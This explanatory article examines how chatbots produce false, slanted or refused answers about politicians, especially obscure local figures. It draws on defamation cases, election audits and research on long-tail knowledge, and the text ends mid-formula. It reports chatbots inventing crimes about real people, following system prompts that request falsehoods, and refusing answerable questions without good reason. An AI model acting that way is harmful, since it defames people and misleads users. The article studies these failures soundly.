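# Political bias and factual distortion in chatbot answers about local and historical figures

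## How a chatbot produces an account of a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. People use them, much as they use encyclopedias and search engines, to look up politicians, including current candidates, former local mayors and historical statesmen. Many of the answers are accurate, but others contain errors, flatter the person or leave out a scandal that ended their career. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have tested how often this happens and why.

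Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The company or public body that offers the chatbot to users is its operator. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT's models and operates the chatbot, but a newspaper, a party or a ministry can rent a model from a developer and offer its own chatbot.

### How many people look things up this way

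Searching for information is among the most common uses of chatbots in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which found that about half use chatbots. In August 2024 a third said they had ever used one, though Pew worded that question differently. The detailed tables in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) put users at 49 percent of adults. Of those users, 86 percent search for information with a chatbot, or 42 percent of all adults. A photo caption in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR on November 2, wrongly gives the 42 percent as a share of chatbot users.

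Politics is a small part of chatbot use. Only 13 percent of adults get news from chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections, most of them to learn about candidates or issues. But 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so someone who types a mayor's name into Google may get a machine-written account without opening a chatbot. None of these figures measures how many people look up a particular politician, and the 8 percent probably misses many of them, since a question about a mayor of the 1970s would not usually count as election information.

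### What the model has stored

In an invented case, X was mayor of a town of 40,000 people from 1971 to 1983. He built a ring road and a swimming pool, and he resigned after a court convicted him of taking money from a building contractor. A resident who has seen his name on a street sign asks a chatbot, "Who was mayor X and what is he known for?"

The model's unaided answers about a person draw on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns from web pages, books and other text. The model predicts each next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct prediction more likely. After training, the model has these parameters but no archive of the pages. If hundreds of pages described Mayor X's trial, the parameters will make words about a trial more likely when his name comes up. If only three pages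 mention him, they will have little effect on the parameters, and the text that follows his name will depend more on patterns in text about mayors in general.

A chatbot may fail to recall a fact even when it has stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to just before the fact, then had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the same fact without that text, two of them in the reverse direction (for a statement that X opened the pool, a reverse question would be who opened it). They counted a fact as known only if the model answered all four correctly more than half the time. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had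 stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly. When the models generated intermediate text before answering, known as "thinking", the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent.

Recall was worst for facts from little-read pages. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63 percent of the facts it had stored from those pages, compared with 85 percent from popular ones. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so a chatbot is likely to do worse on a mayor who has no article there than on anyone in the test.

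### What a search adds

Most current chatbots can also use retrieval, which means searching the web or a document store when a question is asked and writing the answer from the results, but they don't do this every time. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked two of its models more than 600 questions about the US midterms and reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that the models searched on 92 and 95 percent of them. These high rates may not carry over to a question about X, who left office in 1983, because nothing in the question calls for current information.

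If the chatbot does search, it rarely searches for the user's exact words. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the results and may then send narrower ones. It can also use the user's approximate location and, if the user has switched memory on, things the user told it earlier. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) describes the same process for political topics. A question about inflation, for example, also sets off searches on consumption tax, fuel subsidies and wages. The choice of query matters a great deal for X. The resident typed neither "achievements" nor "trial", but a search for X's name with the first word will bring up the ring road, and a search with the second will bring up the court case.

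The search can return only what the search engine holds. A website can appear in ChatGPT's results only if it allows OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. If the town's newspaper blocks the crawler, or its issues from 1983 exist only on paper, the search cannot find the best account of the trial. A few kinds of pages dominate the results. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants and found Wikipedia among the most cited sources for most of them. Facebook was in the top ten for all but Perplexity.

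The model then condenses its sources, perhaps turning a Wikipedia paragraph, a page from the town's website and an obituary into 150 words. It has to leave out most of what they contain, and no rule determines what it keeps. For well-covered subjects, much of the remaining distortion may arise at this step. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes a test of election questions in which chatbots avoided some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still gave voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

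### What training and instructions do to the wording

Fine-tuning is later training that shapes how the model answers, often using people's ratings of its replies. Anthropic, for instance, rewards replies that reflect chosen values and traits, and it aims for Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth. Fine-tuning is why a chatbot answers the question about X, whereas a model that has only been pretrained might continue it with more questions. It also gives the answer its tone, which can mislead. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that training after pretraining amplifies confident false statements. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors the researchers had flagged and confirmed 493 as outright falsehoods, such as the statement that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. The checked errors came from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than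 the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in a product like ChatGPT.

The operator adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt is meant to supply up-to-date information and encourage behaviour such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares successive versions of Anthropic's prompts, found that the one for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump is the current president. Without that line, the model would answer that he was not, because its training text ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose training text runs later.

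One sentence in a system prompt can change what a chatbot tells millions of people about a politician. System prompts can also ask for false claims, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 goes along with such prompts more often than recent Claude models do, at least under some conditions. Outsiders can read only some of the prompts in use. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off, but it does not publish the versions used with search on. Its updates to these prompts do not apply to chatbots that other operators build on Claude.

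### Why memory and retrieval fail differently

When a chatbot answers from its training data alone, its errors are mainly invented or outdated claims. It may credit a person with opening a hospital he never opened, merge him with someone of the same name, or describe a mayor who lost the last election as still in office. The wording doesn't reveal the error, and the reader has no link to check.

A chatbot that retrieves web pages typically fails by accurately repeating a bad page or by missing a good one. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a government-funded chatbot, not yet open to the public, that was to answer questions about the European Union before a national referendum. The experts who checked its answers objected to at least one source in over a third of those written from a web search, nearly always because they considered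 the source unreliable or irrelevant. The answers were fluent and on topic, so a reader could not have told from the prose that a source was poor. The country's most used and most trusted news outlet never appeared among the sources.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers asked six models to cite their sources. The models gave at least one link in 85 to 98 percent of their replies, but how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy.

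Searching can still be useful. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR consulted, said that an educator whose students did that well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to prefer an internet search, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate. It is unclear how far this helps X. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models with search gave a direct link to the relevant article by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, in 44 to 59 percent of their replies. Somebody has often already checked a prominent claim, so the search only has to find the result,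 but hardly anyone has fact-checked a small-town mayor of the 1970s.

### What is special about local and historical figures

Thousands of independent writers, many of them hostile, have written about a president, and their errors partly cancel out. X may have only a dozen pages written about him, some of which come from sources with a stake in his reputation, such as the town's website, his party's local branch, his family and the foundation that carries his name. For a living candidate, the campaign site may be the longest text available, and the rest may come from websites that imitate an independent local newspaper but serve a party or cause.

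Chatbot answers seem to reflect the mix of pages on the web. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* reports that chatbots cited comparatively little first-hand material about Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party, and the researchers suggest this is because such material makes up a smaller share of the web content about that party. Velez expects current tools to favour the more vocal candidates for a similar reason. Most of the Washington operatives who spoke to NOTUS, a political news outlet, showed little interest in what chatbots say, but some described an early and "somewhat fruitful" effort to shape answers about their side.

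People may disagree about how to judge a historical figure even when the facts are well documented. Two towns or countries can agree on every date in a general's life and still disagree on whether he liberated or occupied them. A chatbot that answers in one paragraph has to choose a word for what he did, and there may be no neutral one.

Readers are also badly placed to notice a problem. Someone who asks about a sitting president can compare the answer with years of news, but a resident who asks about X may know the name only from a street sign. Following the links would help, but Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed browsing from March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. In a separate Pew Research Center survey, about half of those who get news from chatbots said they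 at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and many were unsure what was true. These responses cover only the errors that readers knew enough to suspect.

### False, slanted and refused answers

Complaints about "biased" chatbots run together three different things, which call for different evidence.

An answer is false if it contains a factual error, meaning a statement that the record contradicts or that has no basis in the record. One reliable document is enough to show that a statement such as "X resigned for reasons of health" is false.

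An answer is slanted if its selection, emphasis or wording consistently favors or disfavors the person. An answer with three sentences on the ring road and the pool and none on the conviction can mislead even if every sentence is true. A critic has to show what a fair account would include, because no single document can refute such an answer, and usually has to compare many answers to establish a pattern.

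A chatbot refuses a question when it declines to answer or sends the user elsewhere. "I found no reliable information about this person" is the correct reply when it is true, and for many local figures it would be better than what chatbots produce. Other refusals are a matter of policy. Willison noted that Claude's instructions allow it to decline to give a short answer about a contested figure and to give a longer, more nuanced one instead. If such a policy protects one party's politicians from blunt questions but not the other's, the refusals themselves are slanted.

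Error, slant and refusal are sometimes hard to tell apart. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers in 2024 rated chatbots' answers to voting questions separately for inaccuracy, incompleteness, harm and bias. They judged about half inaccurate, more than a third incomplete or harmful, and only a small portion biased. Proof News listed as inaccurate an answer in which Claude called the allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld the result. The phrase itself is hard to call false. One could equally class the answer as slanted, since it lends weight to a claim that the reviews had rejected, or as a refusal, since it avoids the question.

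The distinction also matters when fixing a chatbot, because correcting one problem can worsen another. An operator can reduce false statements about obscure people by having the chatbot decline more often, but then residents learn nothing about Mayor X. Having the chatbot search every time should also reduce invented claims, but if the first result is the Mayor X Foundation's page, the new answer may contain no errors and still omit the trial.

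## False statements about real people

Some factual errors about people are fairly harmless. According to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), Microsoft's Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate before the 2023 election in the German state of Hesse, though he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. A voter can catch this kind of outdated information by looking at the ballot.

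A misattributed quotation is harder to notice because the words are real and only the speaker is wrong. In one example from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude credited two remarks about the Democrats' presence on social media to Congressman Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed the remarks to Adelita Grijalva, his daughter and successor.

Some false statements describe a crime or scandal that never happened. Bing Chat, for instance, accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobby group financed by drug companies to argue for legal cannabis. In other cases, the event is real and the person took part, but the answer reverses their role. This may be the hardest kind of error to catch, since the names, dates and places can all be right.

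### Brian Hood and the bribery scandal

Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and nearly a decade of court proceedings led to guilty pleas and heavy fines. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, and residents were telling him that ChatGPT was naming him as one of the guilty parties, as Prakash reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (2023). Hood later told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that the answers were five or six paragraphs long, and that some paragraphs were entirely correct but others falsely claimed he had spent 30 months in jail.

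The error probably comes from the way language models learn. Reports on the scandal put Hood's name near words such as "bribes", "charged" and "guilty". A model that has learned those associations, but not who did what, can easily produce a false statement that he was guilty.

In late March 2023, Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the errors or face a defamation suit. By Hood's account, the company ignored the letter, then replied aggressively after several reminders and pointed to a small disclaimer on its website. But it did change ChatGPT. The newer version described his role correctly, and the older one returned an error message when someone asked about his past.

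No court ruled on the matter. Hood told The Courier that he gave up largely because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and OpenAI's corrections had reduced the damages he could win. Wilding (2024), a media scholar in Sydney, adds that the case was also difficult because OpenAI was in another country and Hood would have had to prove that enough people had seen the false claim. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, instead cites Hood's lawyer and describes a quiet settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. The accounts differ on whether Hood dropped the case or settled it, but in both, OpenAI acted on the false claim.

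The error message blocked the true story along with the false one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 507* links Hood's case to reports from November 2024 that ChatGPT was mishandling names connected with defamation claims.

### Blackburn, Starbuck and the American lawsuits

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a model that Google offers to software developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had produced a story about a state trooper and a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation existed and that her campaign took place in 1998. She called the answer defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended the model for factual questions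 from the public. Developers could still access it in other ways.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, filed his first suit in 2025 against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

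In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. The ruling in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI tools between August and October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assaults, the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, a shooting, and participation in the Capitol riot, an accusation made on four separate days. He also alleges that the tools made up sources for their claims. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true.

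Starbuck says he began warning Google in December 2023, when he learned that its earlier chatbot, Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him for about two months, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent further letters in the summer of 2025, and all 22 statements date from after those letters. Google argues that Starbuck deliberately misused the tools to make them produce falsehoods, and that he had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, 2025).

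Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what the tools wrote or why. Starbuck's claim will still be hard to prove, because a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The same rule would apply to almost any American politician who brought such a case.

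Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. Walters had no part in that lawsuit. OpenAI won the case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the journalist had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and found the claim suspicious.

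James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. He alleges that they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that similar claims kept appearing until at least late September 2026. A federal judge let part of his case proceed that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews and that Google is challenging the decision.

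### The Bing Chat study of 2023

Court cases show that serious errors happen, but not how often they happen. Two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, made one of the first attempts to count them. Between August 21 and October 2, 2023, they asked Bing Chat, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's search engine, about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held that October.

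The researchers developed the questions with political scientists and local journalists to resemble what voters might type. They wrote 3,515 questions, but Bing's defences against automated access limited them to 867. They ran these repeatedly and collected 5,759 conversations. Thirteen people who knew the languages and the local politics then graded 1,374 of the answers.

The graders found factual errors in 420 answers (31 percent), classed 538 (39 percent) as evasive, and judged only 416 (30 percent) fully accurate. The evasive category includes refusals and changes of subject, but also error-free answers that warned the information might be incomplete, so the figure overstates the problem. Some refusals were also sensible, such as when a user asked whom to vote for. But Bing Chat sometimes refused without good reason, saying that the candidates in a Swiss canton had not been announced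 when the list was already public.

The same question could get a correct answer on one date and a wrong one on another. The researchers asked 13 times in German who was running in Hesse. On August 21 the answer included Bouffier and another outdated name, on August 24 it was correct, and a week later it was wrong again. About a fifth of the answers to this question were correct, although the right names were available online throughout.

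Bing Chat invented scandals mostly in response to a leading question. The researchers asked it to explain why there were allegations of corruption against a named candidate, and it usually made some up. In one story, a Swiss candidate wrote to the judiciary and falsely accused a member of parliament over an illegal donation from a Libyan businessman. When the researchers repeated a question, they never got the same invented story twice.

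A voter who has heard a rumour might well ask such a question, so the test is fair, but it measures something different from "Who is X?" Newer models also have trouble with false premises. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, models correctly answered 88 to 96 percent of well-formed news questions but only 19 to 70 percent of questions containing a subtle falsehood. The most vulnerable model accepted the made-up fact 64 percent of the time.

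Microsoft promised improvements after seeing the first results. In a small retest, Bing Chat gave better polling figures and correctly described one scandal that the researchers had reported to the company. But it invented a story in two of three new runs of the corruption question. In one, it falsely said that a Swiss politician had sat on the board of an airline.

### Forum AI's study of 2026

Bing Chat's answers from 2023 are a poor guide to those of current products. Forum AI, an American company, published a much larger audit in May 2026. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care and other news topics, and collected 12,542 answers.

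Forum AI calls these answers "expert-judged", but experts did not read them all. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other specialists from both parties defined the criteria for a good answer. In *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the company describes how such experts test the criteria on real answers and revise them until the experts' judgments are consistent. Language models then use the criteria to grade other models' answers on a large scale. Forum AI adjusted these judge models until they agreed with the expert consensus 86 percent of the time.

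About 30 percent of the chatbots' answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had errors in about 9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 25 percent, Claude in 41 percent and Grok in 43 percent. On elections, nearly 36 percent of answers contained an error, and nearly 52 percent of Grok's did, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives error rates of 44 percent for breaking news and 26 percent for questions that stay the same over time. It also reports that the chatbots misattributed quotations to public figures "hundreds of times", and that Claude did so most often.

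These figures count answers rather than individual mistakes, and they do not measure how serious each mistake was. An answer that gets a share price wrong by a few dollars counts as much as one that falsely says someone was convicted of a crime. The figures also cover news in general, so they do not show how often a chatbot gets a politician's biography wrong.

The most widely repeated figure was 90 percent, the share of election answers that Forum AI considers flawed in some material way. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, misreported it in the headline as the share of the time that the tools are "wrong". The 90 percent includes partisan lean and poor choice of sources, such as citing a foreign state's media, as well as factual errors. If 36 percent of election answers contained a factual error and 90 percent were flawed overall,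 about 54 percent were flawed without containing a factual error.

Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its services seem more useful when chatbots look bad. Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, founded it with a former Meta colleague. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), it sells evaluations of AI systems for a monthly fee and supplies AI companies with training data, and its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, a rival chatbot maker. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes checking by outsiders more important. Anthropic said in response that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The judges and experts disagreed in 14 percent of cases, which is more than ChatGPT's whole error rate, so ChatGPT's rate in particular could be well off.

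Other tests have produced both higher and lower figures. In a study by European public broadcasters, journalists checked more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found factual inaccuracies in 20 percent. The headline figure, 45 percent, again combined answers with any significant problem, most often with sources, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Before the 2026 Scottish election, the think tank Demos asked chatbots about three real constituencies and received misinformation, including invented scandals, in response to 34 percent of its questions, according to Anchor Change.

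The most encouraging result comes from States United, an American non-profit that tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in swing states, including who the candidates were. In 2025 it found errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. CyberScoop reports that it found no errors when it repeated the test in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. Election offices publish clear answers to many of these questions, and companies had good reason to prepare for them. Companies do not prepare in the same way for questions about a Scottish constituency or a local figure with few independent sources.

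### Whether the errors favour one side

Blackburn and Starbuck both regard the false claims about them as political. But a false and damaging claim about one conservative is not enough to show political bias. If a chatbot invented scandals about 5 percent of the conservatives and 5 percent of the progressives people asked about, it would be unreliable, but its errors would not favor either side. If the figures were 8 percent for conservatives and 2 percent for progressives, that would be evidence of bias, whatever the cause.

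A count of false statements about real people has to include the flattering ones. During the Bavarian election campaign, a scandal broke over an antisemitic leaflet that Hubert Aiwanger, the state's deputy prime minister, had allegedly distributed as a schoolboy. Bing Chat wrote in one answer that the leaflet was about the coronavirus, and in another that he had not distributed it. Both errors helped him. But Bing Chat also claimed that his party had fallen in the polls because of the affair, when it had risen. Someone who had seen only one of these answers could have accused the chatbot of bias for or against Aiwanger, depending on the answer.

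Lawsuits and complaints cannot show whether chatbots are politically biased, because they don't record how many people chatbots described correctly. Blackburn, Starbuck and Walters are all on the American right, which could be because models are biased against conservatives or because conservatives are quicker to look for such errors and publicise them. Similarly, if people ask about rape or corruption only for one party's politicians, they will find invented crimes only for those politicians. Hood and Keene report similar errors in cases where party politics plays no obvious role.

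Starbuck's strongest evidence of a systematic error is the claim about the Capitol riot. Google's tools allegedly repeated it on four days, and Meta's chatbot made it too, whereas Bing Chat invented different scandals each time. A plausible cause is that text about conservative activists often mentions January 6. If so, chatbots should make the same false claim about other conservative activists and rarely about progressive ones. That would be a directional error even if nobody at either company had intended it. A simple test would be to ask the same neutral question about fifty activists on each side.

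Starbuck himself argues instead that Google's AI admitted to an engineered bias against people Google's executives disagree with. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence (Claims Journal, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses it as a possible way to prove actual malice. The admission is weak evidence of how Google built the model, because a language model can make up a confession as easily as a criminal record, and Starbuck's whole case is that this one makes things up. Google's internal documents would be much better evidence.

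Neither of the two large studies shows whether the chatbots' factual errors favor one political side. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics marked 103 of their 1,374 answers as politically imbalanced, for example because an answer gave only one party's position, but they did not break down the factual errors by party. Forum AI measured political direction only for its neutrality test. When ChatGPT failed that test, it leaned left about 16 times as often as right. The ratio was 13 to 1 for Claude and 5 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok leaned right 4 times as often as left. News reports that put these ratios next to the error rates can give the impression that the errors lean the same way, but Forum AI's published summary does not show that.

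Forum AI's examples are too few to establish that chatbots' factual errors follow their political slant, and it picked them to illustrate inaccuracy. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual American childcare costs are. Grok overstated the damage to Iran's armed forces. One could read the first two examples as favoring the left and the third as favoring the right, in line with each chatbot's slant, but none of them concerns a person. In the Grijalva case, Claude confused one Democrat with another, which helped neither party.

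A reliable test for party bias would need many answers. With 100 answers per party and an error rate of around 30 percent, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points could easily be chance. Invented crimes are rarer, so testing for bias in them would take far larger samples. If a chatbot invented crimes for 2 percent of one party's candidates and 4 percent of the other's, researchers would need roughly 1,100 candidates from each party for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare candidates who are about equally well known, because chatbots make more mistakes about obscure people. Otherwise, a chatbot could make more errors about a party with many first-time candidates even if the party's politics had no effect on the answers.

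## Why lesser-known people are described less accurately

Chatbots make more mistakes about obscure people mainly because their training text contains less about them. Researchers established the link in 2022 and 2023 with models that are now out of date. Newer models can recall far more facts, but they still do worse on little-known subjects than on famous ones.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

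In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took two standard sets of factual questions and counted how many documents in 2.1 terabytes of training text supported each answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then compared the counts with how accurately models answered without search. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around 10 documents supported the answer, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did.

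People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a smaller model, then trained another without the documents that supported a sample of the answers. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many supporting documents, while both did badly on questions that had had few.

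A person's name can appear on many pages without helping a model much. For facts with fewer than five supporting documents, the number of pages that mentioned only the person no longer predicted accuracy. Mayor X has a street named after him, so his name may appear in hundreds of addresses, but those addresses wouldn't teach a model about his trial. Even pages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer often don't say how the two are related. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their supporting documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Such gaps may also explain ChatGPT's error about Brian Hood.

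Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured fame more simply, by monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as someone's occupation or a film's director. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35 percent correctly overall but only 19 percent of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Some of its correct answers were probably guesses, because a model can often infer a nationality from a name. So a chatbot that correctly gives an obscure mayor's nationality may have no other information about him.

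The two teams disagreed about whether larger models would solve the problem. In PopQA, a model with 20 billion parameters answered 16 percent of questions about the least popular subjects correctly, almost as many as GPT-3. Mallen and colleagues concluded that size helps mainly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that size also helps with rare facts, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters to match human accuracy.

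That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts that appear on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, although Gemini recalled fewer of the facts from little-read pages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review by Google researchers, still describes failures on rarely mentioned knowledge as persistent and poorly understood.

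### Scoring a biography claim by claim

A biography contains dozens of facts, and some can be right while others are wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits each biography into short claims and checks each one against a reference source. A biography's score is the share of its claims that the source supports. A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out the people it declined to describe.

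Suppose a chatbot writes: "X was mayor from 1971 to 1983. An engineer by training, he built the ring road and the swimming pool, and he resigned for health reasons."

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| X was mayor | Supported |
| His term began in 1971 | Supported |
| His term ended in 1983 | Supported |
| He was an engineer by training | Not supported (no mention in the record) |
| He built the ring road | Supported |
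| He built the swimming pool | Supported |
| He resigned | Supported |
| He resigned for health reasons | Not supported (the record gives another reason) |

Six of the eight claims have support, so the biography scores 75 percent. The invented reason for the resignation counts no more than the invented training as an engineer. FActScore measures how much of a text is accurate and does not penalize omissions, so removing both claims would raise the score to 100 percent even though the biography would still omit the conviction.

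Min and colleagues had people check AI-written biographies of 183 individuals against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography. The opening usually gives a nationality and a profession, which many pages repeat, and an early mistake can lead to others. An accurate first sentence is therefore not a sign that the rest is reliable.

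Perplexity's accuracy also fell by about half for obscure people, even though it can search the web. Some of its errors were small changes to a correct source, such as turning a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award into "Pitcher of the Year". Search worked much better in the tests with short questions. With a Wikipedia search, a model of only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on PopQA's least popular subjects. Each of those questions needed a single fact from a reliable encyclopedia. A biography needs many facts, and a web search for a local figure may find few reliable pages, a problem known as a data void.

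Everyone in the FActScore study had a Wikipedia page, so even the 16 percent figure is for people who are better documented than many mayors. There are still few tests of chatbot biographies of minor politicians and local officials. The newer benchmarks (standard tests) discussed below cover subjects such as law, medicine and science, or general encyclopedia entries. The closest recent evidence comes from election questions, such as those Demos asked about three Scottish constituencies, but most election questions are not about a person's life.

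Cost is one likely reason for this gap. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check each biography against Wikipedia. To check a biography of Mayor X, someone would have to read council minutes, court records and old newspapers. They would then have to do the same for perhaps a hundred other mayors to learn much about how accurately chatbots describe mayors in general.

### Why a model invents a birthday

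A fact's rarity explains why a model doesn't know it, but not why the model makes up an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where "hallucination" means a plausible false statement. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

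The first half of their argument concerns a base model, which has gone through pretraining but not fine-tuning. It has four main premises:

- The training text contains no false statements, so the model cannot pick up errors from it.
- The facts are arbitrary. Nothing else about a person helps to work out the birthday, and every date is equally likely in advance.
- People ask about individuals in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.
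- The model is calibrated in a limited sense: the statements to which it gives a high probability make up about the same share of its own output as of the training text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because a model that is generally over- or underconfident predicts text less well.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of statements that are the only mention, called the singleton rate, is then 20 percent. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how much is missing from the text. In this example, about one in five further birthday statements would be about someone whose birthday the text never gave.

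A calibrated base model also produces birthdays for such people, and each guess has one chance in 365 of being right. Its error rate should therefore be about 20 percent × 364/365, or 19.9 percent. The formal theorem is slightly more cautious. It sets a lower limit of

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

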